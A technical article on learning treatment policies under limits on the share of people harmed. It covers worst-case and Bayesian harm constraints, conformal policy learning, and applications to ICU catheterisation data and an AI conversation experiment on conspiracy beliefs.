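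The cap also moves group B up the ranking to tie with group C. B's ratio of reward to harm rises from 0.67 to 1 because the rule discounts harm for the people whom treatment could harm most. Under a limit of 0.10, the rule treats all of A and uses the rest of the limit on B, C or a mixture. Each choice gains 0.14, but worst-case harm ranges from 0.1025, if C comes first, to 0.11, if the rest of the limit all goes to B.

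With the values of α that Wu, Jiang and Luo suggest, the rule in this example is the same as the pessimistic one, because group B makes up 30% of the population and so the 90% and 95% quantiles are both 0.3. The cap takes effect at small α when the features are detailed enough that only a few people have the highest values of γ(x).

### What the cap does guarantee

We can work out how far the conservative rule may overshoot. Any γ(x) equals its capped value plus the part cut off, which is max(0, γ(x) − q). Therefore

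H(π) ≤ E[π(X) min(q, γ(X))] + E[π(X) max(0, γ(X) − q)] ≤ λ + E[max(0, γ(X) − q)].

The excess over the limit is at most the average amount cut off. In the example, this average is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and treating everyone with λ = 0.155 gives exactly this excess.

A rougher bound on the excess needs only q and α. The rule treats only people with a positive average effect, for whom γ(x) is below one half, and at most a share α of people have a γ(x) above q. The excess is therefore at most α(0.5 − q) when q is below 0.5. With α = 0.10 and q = 0.2, this gives 0.03, so a nominal limit of 5% becomes a real limit of 8%. With α = 0.05 and the same q, the real limit is 6.5%.

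Subtracting the possible excess from λ in advance would keep the rule's harm rate within the limit, but the cap would then have no purpose. Every policy that meets this stricter condition also meets the condition of the pessimistic rule, so the pessimistic rule would earn at least as much reward under the same guarantee.

In simulations by Wu, Jiang and Luo, the conservative rule kept the harm rate near or below the limit. The simulated potential outcomes were either independent or positively correlated given the features, so true harm was well below the worst case. A rule could therefore underestimate the worst case and still stay under the limit, so these simulations cannot confirm a guarantee that should hold for every population compatible with the data.

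### Bayesian chance-constrained learning

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, develop a method that uses a chance constraint, which is a limit on the probability of an unwanted event. Their constraint limits the posterior probability that a policy makes a group with the same features worse off on average than an existing policy would.

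Their basic measure, the average conditional risk or ACRisk, is the share of the population in such groups. If the baseline is no treatment and the policy uses no lottery, it equals

E[π(X) 1{τ(X) < 0}].

In their illustration, two policies both raise the average outcome by 1. One raises it by 4 in half of the population and lowers it by 2 in the other half, so its ACRisk is 0.5. The other raises it by 1 in both halves, so its ACRisk is 0. A decision maker can also count a group as harmed only if its average outcome falls by more than some tolerance.

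ACRisk depends on the sign of τ(x), whereas the harm rate depends on how treatment affects individuals within the group. In the three-group example, treating everyone has an ACRisk of 0, although it may harm 18.5% of people. Conversely, a treatment that lowers everyone's success rate by one percentage point has an ACRisk of 1, although it may harm only 1% of people. Jia and colleagues also define the harm rate, calling it average individual risk. They mention controlling an upper bound on it as one possible strategy, but leave policy learning with this measure to future research.

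ACRisk also depends on which features are used. Adding the blood test, which reveals a negative average effect in half of group C, raises the ACRisk of treating everyone from 0 to 0.15, because that half makes up 15% of the population.

### The algorithm

Because τ(x) is unknown, the method limits the posterior mean of the ACRisk, which Jia and colleagues call PACRisk. For each x, let b(x) be the posterior mean of τ(x) and let r(x) be the posterior probability that τ(x) is negative. For any fixed values of the effects, the ACRisk is an average of π(X) over people whose τ(X) is negative. Averaging over the posterior as well replaces the indicator 1{τ(X) < 0} with its probability, r(X). With no treatment as the baseline, the problem becomes

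maximise E[π(X)b(X)] subject to E[π(X)r(X)] ≤ ε,

where ε is the chosen limit. This is the knapsack problem again, with r(x) in place of h(x). The constraint is linear in the policy, so standard optimisation software can often handle it. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a Bayesian model of the effects to the data and draw many possible versions of τ(x) from the posterior.
2. At each x, average the draws to get b(x), and take the share of draws below zero to get r(x).
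3. Search the permitted policies for the one with the highest average b(x) among those whose average r(x) is at most ε.

The model can be very flexible because step 3 uses only draws from it. Jia and colleagues use sums of many small decision trees, as well as Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on smooth functions.

Jia and colleagues illustrate the constraint with two groups defined by a binary feature. In one group the posterior for the average effect is normal with mean 10 and variance 100, and in the other it is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.1. Maximising the expected outcome means treating both groups. The probability of a negative effect is about 16% in the group with the larger mean and below 0.1% in the other. If the groups are equally large, treating both has a PACRisk of about 0.08. Under a limit of 0.05 and without a lottery, the policy treats only the group with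 the smaller mean, which reduces the expected gain from 5.5 to 0.5. They acknowledge that the constraint can be overly conservative for someone who only wants the highest average.

PACRisk is a mean, so it has the same weakness as the average guarantee. A PACRisk of 0.05 may mean that 5% of people are certainly in groups that lose on average, or that there is a 5% chance that the whole population loses. Controlling the probability that ACRisk exceeds some limit would require a different constraint that depends on how the uncertainty about different groups is related.

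More data also relax this constraint without reducing possible harm. Suppose a trial enrols 400 people from the three groups in proportion to their size, assigns half to treatment and observes success rates equal to the true ones. With a weak prior, the probability of a negative effect is close to zero in group A, about 1% in B and 15% in C. Treating everyone has a PACRisk of about 0.048, so it meets a limit of 0.05. With 4,000 people, the PACRisk falls to about 0.0001, but the worst-case harm rate is still 0.185.

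### Simulations and a wartime scoring system

The preprint of the same paper, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), tests the method on samples of 50 to 500 people with two features, each between −1 and 1. Treatment raises the average outcome only where both features are positive. ACRisk rose as the limit was loosened, then levelled off at its value without any constraint. It was also higher with smaller samples and noisier outcomes.

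A limit of around 0.05 gave a better average outcome than no limit, especially in small or noisy samples, because the limit kept the policy from acting on large but unreliable estimates. Caution has an advantage in this design, however, because treatment lowers the average outcome in three quarters of the population. If most effects were positive, not acting on uncertain ones would be more likely to reduce the reward.

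Jia and colleagues also simulated data without overlap, in which an existing rule had treated everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it. Any comparison of treated and untreated people on the same side of the cutoff then has to rely on the prior. With 200 people and noisy outcomes, a prior that assumed a smoother effect extrapolated further from the observed cases, which raised the ACRisk of the learned policy. The average outcome generally fell, although under strict limits it was slightly higher with the smoother prior.

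Their application has the same difficulty. During the Vietnam War, the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to give each region a security score from 1 to 5, and Air Force commanders consulted the scores when choosing targets for air strikes. Fixed tables combined 20 measures of military, political, social and economic conditions into the score. Regions with the same inputs always got the same score, so there are no data on how those regions would have fared with a different score.

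Jia and colleagues used data on 1,954 regions from late 1969, 1,024 of which were targeted, and measured safety, economic conditions and civic society in January 1970. They looked for new tables that improved expected outcomes, while limiting the posterior mean share of regions whose expected outcome would be worse than under the original tables. They also required that a better input never lower the score. Looser limits changed more entries in the tables and raised the expected outcome. The learned tables rated most regions as more secure and generally gave less weight to military factors and more to social and economic ones.

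These gains are expectations under the model, since nobody ever used the new tables. They also depend on the assumption that a new scoring system would have affected commanders' decisions only through the scores. A sensitivity analysis with smoother and less smooth priors gave results consistent with the main findings. This is reassuring about the choice of smoothness, but it does not replace observations of regions under other scores.

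### When the prior decides

With overlap, data from a large enough trial outweigh any reasonable prior about τ(x). This does not happen with the harm rate h(x), because trial data determine only the success rates μ0(x) and μ1(x). Once these are known, the posterior for h(x) is the prior for h(x) given those rates, however many people the trial enrolled.

Take group A, where h lies between 0 and 0.2. Treating the whole group breaks a 5% limit if h is above 0.125. After an unlimited trial, the posterior probability of a breach depends on the prior:

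| Prior for h in group A, given the success rates | Probability of breaking the 5% limit |
|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 0.2 equally likely | 0.375 |
| Density falls in a straight line from its highest value at 0 to zero at 0.2 | 0.14 |
| All correlations from 0 to 0.5 equally likely | 0 |

With α = 0.2, treating all of group A is forbidden under the uniform prior but allowed under the other two. More trials of the same treatment could not show which prior is right.

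A prior for several groups must also specify how their harm rates are related. Suppose the prior is uniform over the range of h in each of the three groups. If the three harm rates are independent, treating everyone has about a 5% probability of breaking a limit of 0.15. If they always occupy the same relative position in their ranges, the probability is about 19%. Assuming independence is riskier with more groups, because high and low values cancel out. With thousands of small groups, the posterior puts almost all its probability near half the worst-case overall harm rate, although the data contain no evidence for this.

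A Bayesian can avoid this by applying the posterior guarantee to the worst-case harm rate, E[π(X)γ(X)]. This rate depends only on the success rates, so with overlap the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. The worst-case harm rate of treating all of group A is 0.08. Under all three priors, the posterior probability that it exceeds the limit approaches 1 if λ is 0.05 and 0 if λ is 0.10.

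## How much reward did harm limits cost in simulations and hospital data?

Wu, Jiang and Luo compared five rules on simulated people and then on the records of intensive-care patients. The reward rule treats everyone whose estimated average effect τ(x) is positive. The other four also keep estimated harm under a limit of 0.02 or 0.05. Two of them are the pessimistic rule and the conservative rule, whose cap is set here at the 90% quantile. The independence rule assumes that the potential outcomes are independent given the features, and the correlation rule assumes that ρ(x) is at least 0.1.

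### A simulation in which the true harm is known

Each simulated person has three features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Write S for the average of the three, U for an unobserved factor with the same distribution, and Φ for the standard normal distribution function. The chances of a good outcome are

Φ(S + δU) without treatment, and Φ(S + δU/2 + 0.2) with it.

δ sets how strongly the unobserved factor links the two outcomes. Given the features, the outcomes are independent at δ = 0 and positively correlated at δ = 1 and δ = 2, with correlations of roughly 0.2 and 0.4 for someone with average features. Wu, Jiang and Luo did 1,000 runs per setting, each with 1,000 people. Because they generated both potential outcomes, they could count exactly how many people each rule harmed.

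At the 0.05 limit, the reward rule harmed far more people than allowed at every value of δ. The four limited rules cut the harm rate from about 0.15 to about 0.05, while the reward fell from about 0.56 to 0.52. Rules that harmed more people also achieved higher rewards. Among the four limited rules, the correlation rule harmed the most people, followed by the independence rule. The conservative and pessimistic rules harmed the fewest, at similar rates.

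Which rule did best depended on δ:

| Link between the outcomes | Best rule within the 0.05 limit | Correlation rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | Independence | Slightly over the limit, because its assumption is false |
| Positive (δ = 1 or 2) | Correlation | Under the limit, with more reward than the other limited rules |

The overshoot at δ = 0 is predictable because the correlation rule assumes a correlation of 0.1 when the true value is zero. This understates harm by about an eighth for almost everyone, so a policy whose harm rate the rule estimates at exactly 0.05 has a true rate of about 0.057. The pattern was similar at the 0.02 limit.

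### Was the loss of reward small?

The harm limit reduced the gain from treatment by about two thirds. Half of the simulated people do well without treatment, so a policy of treating nobody has a reward of 0.50. With the limit, the reward fell from 0.56 to 0.52, a drop that Wu, Jiang and Luo call minor, and the gain over treating nobody fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

The next table gives the results for δ = 0, assuming the success rates are known exactly, so none of the loss comes from estimation.

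| Policy | Share treated | True harm rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0% | 0 | 0.500 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 0.176 | 0.569 |
| Best policy under a 0.05 limit, true h(x) known | 37% | 0.050 | 0.521 |
| Pessimistic rule under a 0.05 limit | 30% | 0.038 | 0.516 |
| Treat a random 28% | 28% | 0.050 | 0.520 |

Treatment raises everyone's chance of success here, so the policy with the highest reward treats everyone. The learned reward rule earned slightly less because estimation errors led it to leave some people untreated. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the harm limit. Even someone who knew every h(x) could gain only 0.021 under the limit, and the pessimistic rule gains 0.005 less than that because it doesn't know h(x).

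That second loss is small because the rules select people whose worst-case harm rate is not far above their true harm rate. The average effect is largest, at 8 percentage points, among people with a middling outlook, but so is the possible harm. The best policy under the limit therefore leaves out everyone whose chance of doing well without treatment is between about 27% and 66%. It treats people who would probably do well without treatment and people who would probably do badly, and the pessimistic rule loses little by assuming the worst case for them.

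The last row of the table shows that targeting adds little reward in this simulation. A lottery that ignores the features and treats 28% of people at random also meets the harm limit, and it earns almost as much as the best policy. This is because the ratio τ(x)/h(x) hardly varies between people. Treatment helps about 1.4 people for each one it harms in nearly every group, so a rule can reduce harm only by treating fewer people. Good targeting would add much more reward for Mueller and Pearl's women and men, whose ratios are infinity and 1.3 respectively.

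The δ = 0 case didn't really test the conservative rule either, because with known success rates and a 0.05 limit it is identical to the pessimistic rule. The conservative rule's cap lowers the figure for the tenth of people with the highest γ(x), who are in the middle. The pessimistic rule would not treat them anyway, and the cap is too slight to change that.

Two other features of the design favour all the limited rules. The unobserved factor never influences who gets treatment, so there is no hidden confounding. The probit regression that Wu, Jiang and Luo fit also has the correct form for both success rates at every value of δ. The design doesn't include a negative correlation, which could make the independence rule break the limit too.

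### Right heart catheterisation

The hospital data are the catheterisation records that Wu, Ding and colleagues used to bound the harm rate. They come from SUPPORT, a study of critically ill patients in the United States. Of the 5,735 patients, 2,184 were catheterised within 24 hours of admission, and 3,817 survived beyond 30 days, which counts as the good outcome. The models use 50 features, including diagnoses, vital signs, age and income.

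Wu, Jiang and Luo added a sixth policy for comparison, which is what the doctors actually did. At the 0.05 limit, they found:

| Policy | Share treated | Reward | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 38% | Well below the other policies | 0.055 to 0.079 |
| Reward rule | 75% | Highest, but not significantly above the independence and correlation rules | Well above the limit |
| Pessimistic and conservative rules | About 38 to 40% | Significantly above actual practice | Below actual practice |

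The estimate for actual practice ranges from about 315 to 450 patients, or 14% to 21% of those who had the procedure, depending on the assumptions about the two potential outcomes.

The cautious rules treated about as many patients as the doctors did but scored better on both reward and harm, so they must have chosen different patients. The three-group example shows how this can happen. Suppose doctors treat the patients with the poorest outlook first, which means all of group B and a quarter of group A. This covers 40% of the population, with a gain of 0.09 and a worst-case harm rate of 0.11. Treating only group A also covers 40%, but the gain is 0.12 and the worst-case harm rate is 0.08.

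At the 0.02 limit, the pessimistic and conservative rules stayed cautious only by treating a much smaller share of patients. The independence and correlation rules treated a moderate share and kept a relatively high reward, with much less estimated harm than the reward rule.

These figures are from the May 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of the October revision mentions two real datasets but does not name them. The comparison is again with past treatment decisions.

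### Why would a reward rule treat 75% of these patients?

The researchers at Case Western Reserve University who first analysed this dataset found that 30-day mortality was 24% higher among patients who had the procedure, according to Relias Media's *Safety of heart catheterization questioned for ICU patients*. With 1,918 deaths in all, that implies about 38% of treated patients died, compared with 31% of the others. The adjusted estimate of Wu, Ding and colleagues, a loss of 5.5 percentage points, is smaller but has the same sign.

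A rule that follows τ(x) nevertheless recommends the procedure for three quarters of the patients. Both findings can be true only if the procedure lowers survival in the remaining quarter by at least 22 points on average, which would be a very large effect for a procedure whose main purpose is to take measurements. It seems more likely that the two analyses produced conflicting estimates of the effect because they fit different models to the same patients.

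If the average effect τ(x) is negative for most patients, a reward maximiser would treat few of them even without a harm limit, and a 5% limit might reduce reward only slightly or not at all. The hospital study therefore can't provide a reliable estimate of how much the limit reduces reward until the estimates of τ(x) are settled.

Hidden confounding adds to the doubt. Doctors may have chosen the procedure for sicker patients, and they may also have chosen it for patients they recognised would benefit for reasons that nobody recorded. In the second case, giving the procedure instead to the patients a rule prefers would cause more deaths, even though the rule's estimated reward is higher.

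### Each rule passes its own test

In the simulation, Wu, Jiang and Luo scored the reward with the actual potential outcomes. For the hospital patients, they had to use the models' predictions, with the estimated μ1(x) for everyone a policy treats and the estimated μ0(x) for everyone else. When the reward rule and the score use the same estimates, no policy can score higher than the reward rule, because that rule picks the larger estimate for each patient.

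Such a score can favour even a worthless rule. Suppose a procedure affects nobody's survival, but by chance the estimated effect is +0.1 in half of the patients and −0.1 in the other half. Treating only the first half appears to raise survival by five percentage points, while doctors who treat a random half appear to achieve nothing, even though the two policies are equally good.

This comparison disadvantages actual practice in another way. A well-fitted model estimates the reward of actual practice at close to the recorded survival rate, 66.6%, because it predicts each patient's survival under the option they received. The learned rules' estimated rewards include predicted survival under options that patients did not receive, which nobody has observed.

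Estimated harm has the same problem, and more data would not cure it. Wu, Jiang and Luo scored every policy in three ways: assuming independence, assuming the worst case, and assuming a correlation of at least 0.1. These are also the figures from which they built the rules. In the three-group example with a 0.10 limit, the scores are:

| Rule | Score under independence | Worst-case score | Score if ρ ≥ 0.1 |
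|---|---|---|---|
| Independence rule (treats everyone) | 0.0985 | 0.185 | 0.082 |
| Pessimistic rule (treats A, C and 5.6% of B) | 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.046 |

The independence rule meets the harm limit if we score it under independence but misses it by a wide margin in the worst case. Wu, Jiang and Luo describe the three scores as a form of sensitivity analysis, and reporting all of them is much more informative than reporting one. Their 95% confidence intervals, from resampling the patients 1,000 times, account for sampling error within each score but not for the choice between scores or hidden confounding.

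A new randomised trial could compare the rewards of a learned rule and usual care without an outcome model, by assigning patients to one or the other and measuring the difference in survival. To check harm, the trial would also have to randomise the procedure itself among the kinds of patients whom the rule treats. This would give their success rates with and without the procedure, and from those the worst-case harm rate. The trial could therefore test whether the pessimistic rule stays under the harm limit. It could confirm that the independence rule does so only if that rule's worst-case harm rate is also below the limit, because no trial can show that the two potential outcomes are independent.

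*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang, 2025) reports harm as a range for ACTG 175, a randomised trial of HIV drugs. It also widens the range to allow for sampling error, so a reader with a harm limit can check whether the whole range falls below that limit.

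## Can the limit be guaranteed with a finite trial and no model?

Every rule so far relies on a model of the success rates and can exceed the harm limit if the model is wrong. Conformal policy learning, which Jin and Egami introduced in 2026, uses models only to rank people and to choose which trial outcomes to count. It then sets the cutoff for treatment by counting what actually happened in the trial. For a randomised trial of any size, it guarantees that

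P(the policy treats the next person and harms them) ≤ α.

Here α is both the harm limit, written λ elsewhere, and the level of a statistical test that the method runs for each new person.

### Ranking a new person among earlier ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the observations are equally likely to appear in any order. Observations drawn independently from one population are exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). For example, draws without replacement from a finite list are exchangeable but not independent.

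Suppose we have a score for each of nine past patients and one new patient. If the ten are exchangeable, the new patient is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that their score is the highest is at most one in ten. With n past patients, define

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

Then P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α, whatever the sample size or distribution of scores. The 1 in the numerator counts the new patient. Without it, p would be zero whenever the new score was the highest, and a valid p-value cannot be zero with positive probability.

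A p-value of this kind is called conformal when the scores measure how well each case conforms to a model's predictions. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) uses such p-values to screen job applicants and candidate drugs. Each hypothesis, such as "this molecule is inactive", concerns the unseen outcome of a single case, whereas a hypothesis usually concerns a fixed property of a population.

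### Each decision as a test

Jin and Egami test the hypothesis that treatment would harm the new person, meaning that Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. A small p-value is evidence against harm, so the policy treats the person only if p ≤ α. The harm limit holds if

P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 and p ≤ α) ≤ α.

This guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary test, which at the 5% level would approve treatment for at most 5% of the people whom treatment would harm. Here, if treatment would harm 4% of the population, the policy could treat everyone in that 4% and still meet a 5% limit.

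### A p-value from the treated arm

The simplest version uses only the trial's treated patients. Treatment can harm only people who do badly with it, so it is enough to control the chance of treating someone with Y(1) = 0. Let μ̂1(x) be a prediction of the success rate with treatment, from a model fitted to other data. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of treated patients who did badly and have μ̂1 at least as high as the new person's) / (1 + number of treated patients).

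Suppose three of 99 treated patients did badly despite having predictions at least as high as the new person's. Then p = 4/100 = 0.04, and a 5% limit allows treatment.

This works because the new person would be one of 100 exchangeable people if we treated them too. We can rank those who do badly by their predictions, from highest to lowest. If the new person is first on this list, their p-value is 0.01, if they are second it is 0.02, and so on, so only the top five places give a p-value of 0.05 or less. The new person is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance that they do badly and get treatment is at most 5%.

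A version for the untreated arm works the same way. It counts untreated patients who did well, since treatment can harm only people who would do well without it.

### Using the more informative arm

Each version counts many people whom treatment would not harm. To combine them, Jin and Egami give every trial participant a proxy label:

Y† = TY + (1 − T)(1 − Y).

A person is flagged if their label is 0, meaning they were treated and had a bad outcome or were untreated and had a good one. Anyone whom treatment would harm does badly with it and well without it, so they are flagged whichever arm they are in. Some people whom treatment would not harm are flagged too, so the number flagged can be higher than the number whom treatment would harm, but never lower.

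Counting both arms everywhere would overstate the possible harm. In group A of the three-group example, 20% of treated people do badly and 50% of untreated people do well, so a balanced trial would flag 35% of the group, although treatment can harm at most 20%. Jin and Egami avoid this with selective calibration, which keeps treated people where the model predicts that 1 − μ1(x) is at most μ0(x), and untreated people everywhere else. If the predictions are right, the share flagged among the people kept equals γ(x).

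| People counted | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Flagged in C | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| Untreated only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Both arms | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| Selective calibration | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.185 |

The choice affects who gets treatment. Suppose the limit is 10% and the policy ranks the groups A, C, B, as the pessimistic rule does. Counting both arms makes group A alone appear to use 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, so the policy would treat nobody. With selective calibration, A uses 0.08 and A and C together use 0.095, so the policy can treat both.

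The full p-value is

p = (1 + number of kept people who have a flag and rank at least as high as the new person) / (1 + number of kept people).

### One p-value from ten people

Suppose a model fitted to earlier data ranks the three groups correctly. Based on the model, we keep treated people in A and C and untreated people in B. Ten more trial participants are available for setting the cutoff (calibration).

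| Person | Group | Arm | Outcome | Kept? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Treated | Good | Yes | No |
| 2 | A | Treated | Bad | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A | Untreated | Good | No | |
| 4 | A | Untreated | Bad | No | |
| 5 | B | Treated | Good | No | |
| 6 | B | Untreated | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | B | Untreated | Bad | Yes | No |
| 8 | C | Treated | Good | Yes | No |
| 9 | C | Treated | Good | Yes | No |
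| 10 | C | Untreated | Good | No | |

A new person from group C arrives. Six people remain in the calibration set, and two of them, persons 2 and 6, have flags. Only person 2's flag counts, because person 2 is in group A, which ranks above C, while person 6 is in group B, which ranks below it. The p-value is (1 + 1)/(1 + 6), or about 0.29. Someone from group A would get the same value, and someone from group B would get 3/7, or about 0.43.

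With a limit of 0.3, the policy would treat people from A and C but not from B. No real decision maker would choose such a high limit, but with six people the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, so the policy would treat no one if the limit were lower than that. To treat anyone, the policy needs at least nine kept people for a limit of 10%, 19 for 5% and 39 for 2.5%.

The cutoff depends only on the trial, so a person's treatment doesn't depend on who else attends the clinic, as it does in the procedure of Wu, Jiang and Luo.

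### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the p-value with an ideal one, p\*, that nobody can calculate. The ideal version flags exactly the people whom treatment would harm.

1. In a balanced trial, a coin toss assigns each person to an arm, and selective calibration keeps one arm at each x. It therefore keeps everyone with probability one half, whatever their features and potential outcomes. The people it keeps are a random sample of the population, so they are exchangeable with the new person.
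2. By the ranking argument for the treated arm, the chance that treatment would harm the new person and p\* ≤ α is at most α.
3. The real flags include everyone with an ideal flag and possibly others. Extra flags can only increase the count, so if treatment would harm the new person, p is at least as large as p\*. The chance that treatment would harm them and p ≤ α is therefore also at most α.

The proof needs three conditions. The trial must have assigned treatment with known probabilities. The new person must come from the same population as the participants, independently of them. The analyst must fit the models to separate data, so that the ranking and the choice of arm do not depend on the outcomes that the method later counts.

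No step requires the models to be accurate. In the earlier example, a trial estimated group C's success rate with treatment as 0.97 instead of 0.95. Under a 10% limit, the pessimistic rule based on this estimate had a worst-case harm rate of 0.106. Conformal policy learning would also move C to the top of the ranking, but it would then count the 5% of treated people in C who actually did badly. With a very large calibration set, it would treat only C and A, with a worst-case harm rate of 0.095.

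A worse model would reduce the reward, but the policy would still comply with the limit. If the model ranked the groups B, C, A, treating B would count 0.09 towards the limit, and adding C would bring the total to 0.105, which exceeds it. The policy would then treat only B, for a gain of 0.06 instead of 0.135. Counting people in the wrong arm also leads to too much caution. In group B, for instance, counting treated people would flag 50% of them instead of 30%.

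### Reaching the best possible reward

The p-value can be read as an estimate of the worst-case harm rate of a policy that treats everyone ranked at least as high as the new person. The rule p ≤ α therefore treats people from the top of the ranking down until this estimate reaches the limit.

As the models converge to the true success rates, the ranking approaches the order of τ(x)/γ(x), and selective calibration keeps the arm that determines γ(x). The running total then converges to the true worst-case harm, and the policy converges to the pessimistic rule, which has the highest reward possible under a worst-case limit. Jin and Egami prove that the reward converges to this optimum regardless of how fast the models converge. The policy must also treat only people for whom the model predicts a positive average effect, because otherwise a generous limit could lead it to treat people who lose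 on average.

Their theorem excludes large groups with the same ratio, because the method has no lottery for treating part of a group.

Jin and Egami also offer a version that treats as many people as possible, starting with those who have the lowest estimated γ(x). Maximising the number treated can be a poor goal. In one simulation, half of the population had a success rate of 0.35 without treatment and 0.65 with it. A quarter almost always did badly, and treatment slightly lowered their success rate. The remaining quarter almost always did well. With a harm limit of 1%, the version that maximises reward gave most of its treatments to the first group, although it could treat only about 3% of the population. The version that maximises the number treated divided its treatments between the other two groups. Treatment therefore had a negative average effect on many of the people it treated,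 even though the policy complied with the harm limit.

### Unlucky trials and unprotected groups

Because the guarantee is an average over datasets, a particular trial can produce a policy that exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit in the three-group example is 9%, the models are right and the calibration set has 500 people. On about a third of datasets, there happen to be few enough flags for the policy to treat both A and C, with a worst-case harm rate of 9.5%. On about 44% it treats only A, and on the rest it treats nobody. The worst-case harm rate averages about 6.7% over all datasets. With continuous features, the policy could stop partway through a group, and the average would be closer to 9%.

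Bates, Candès and colleagues found the same weakness in a related problem in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). In their experiments, inferences from p-values that are valid on average could be systematically invalid for a large fraction of users, those with "unlucky" calibration data. They built stricter p-values that, with high probability, remain valid for a given calibration set, but Jin and Egami do not do the same for harm.

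Like the harm limit, the guarantee concerns a share of everyone rather than a share of the people treated. Error rates for these two groups can differ widely. Jin and Candès predicted which molecules were active against HIV in a dataset where only 3% were. Their prediction sets contained the truth 90% of the time, but about 80% of the molecules that the sets identified as active were inactive. They therefore developed a selection method that limits the share of errors among the selected cases.

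The guarantee doesn't apply within particular groups either. Jin and Egami suggest imposing the limit within each group by calibrating on that group's members alone, but this can greatly reduce the gain. With a 10% limit in every group of the three-group example, the policy could treat only C, because the worst-case harm rate is 20% in A and 30% in B. The gain would fall from 0.135 to 0.015. Each group also needs enough members, at least 39 after selection if the limit is 2.5%.

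### Unequal and unknown chances of treatment

Some trials deliberately give certain kinds of people a higher chance of treatment. Suppose a trial treats 80% of group A and 20% of group C. Selective calibration keeps the treated people in both groups, so it keeps four times as large a share of A as of C. The remedy is to weight each person by the inverse of their chance of being in the calibration set:

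w(x) = 1/(e(x)g(x, 1) + (1 − e(x))g(x, 0)).

Here e(x) is the chance of treatment at x, and g(x, 1) and g(x, 0) are the chances that the method keeps a treated or an untreated person. The weights are 1.25 in group A and 5 in group C. The p-value now sums weights instead of counting people, and the new person adds their own weight to both the numerator and the denominator. Jin and Egami prove that the guarantee still holds for any sample size. But large weights make the method more cautious, because a new person from group C adds 5 to the numerator instead of 1.

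In observational data, e(x) is unknown, so the weights have to be estimated. Jin and Egami call their method for this learn-then-balance. They first fit models for the chance of treatment and for the two success rates, which give preliminary weights and an estimate of γ(x). They then look for the least variable final weights that make the calibration set resemble the full sample in both the average preliminary weight and the estimated worst-case harm among people above the estimated cutoff. This harm determines whether the policy meets the limit.

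The resulting guarantee is doubly robust, meaning that the harm rate is asymptotically at most α if either the preliminary weights or the estimates of γ(x) converge to the truth. If both have errors of order n^(−1/4), the harm rate exceeds α by at most order n^(−1/2). This bound applies to the policy learned from a given dataset, not just to the average over datasets. But neither result is exact in a finite sample, and both assume that the recorded features account for all confounding.

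### Simulations at the worst case

Jin and Egami tested the method on simulated trials with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 participants, using three quarters of each trial to fit the models and the rest for calibration. They used four settings, two of which hid some relevant features from the models. The harm-rate limit was 10%, and they applied each policy to 1,000 new people in each of 200 runs. They set the conditional harm rate equal to γ(x) everywhere, so a policy could not comply merely because the true harm was below the worst case.

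Both versions of conformal policy learning kept the average harm rate close to the limit without exceeding it. Their rewards were close to the best possible, with a moderate gap even where the outcome model had the wrong form. Three other methods exceeded the limit by a wide margin:

- a small decision tree that maximises reward and ignores harm
- the method of Li and colleagues, which assumes a non-negative correlation between the potential outcomes
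- a rule that treats people in order of estimated γ(x) until the estimated total reaches the limit.

The first two failures are unsurprising, since the tree has no harm limit and the simulation violates Li and colleagues' assumption. The third failure is the most informative, because that rule is also designed for the worst case and differs mainly in that it uses its estimates of γ(x) as if they were correct.

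Another experiment varied which arm was more informative. Versions that used only one arm treated more people when that arm was the more informative one and fewer when it was not. Selective calibration often came close to the better of the two versions without requiring advance knowledge of which one that would be.

In tests on observational data with a 5% limit and deliberately wrong models, the harm rate stayed within the limit as long as either the treatment model or the outcome models were correct. When both were wrong, it could exceed the limit by a moderate amount. With random forests, which are flexible models made of many decision trees, the harm rate stayed close to the limit even though the correct form was not specified.

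### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

The real-world test uses an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. A GPT model then tried to talk some of them out of it and had a neutral conversation with others. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

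Jin and Egami defined a good outcome as a belief score below 50 after the conversation. A person is harmed if they score 50 or more after the persuasive conversation but would have scored below 50 after the neutral one. The harm limit was 2.5%. They used 40% of the participants to fit the models, 40% for calibration and the remaining 667 people for testing. The features included age, education, politics, attitudes to AI, initial belief and a numerical summary of the stated theory.

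| Policy | People treated (of 667) | Estimated upper bound on harm (standard error) | Reward (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.100 (0.019) |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% (0.02) | 0.104 (0.018) |
| Conformal, maximising reward | 605 | 2.5% (0.9) | 0.254 (0.025) |
| Conformal, maximising number treated | 615 | 2.1% (0.9) | 0.250 (0.023) |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% (1.1) | 0.274 (0.022) |

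The policy that maximises reward would offer the conversation to 91% of people and keep almost 90% of the gain from treating everyone. It would mainly treat people with firm initial beliefs, for whom the predicted effect is large compared with the possible harm. Familiarity with AI and trust in it make little difference.

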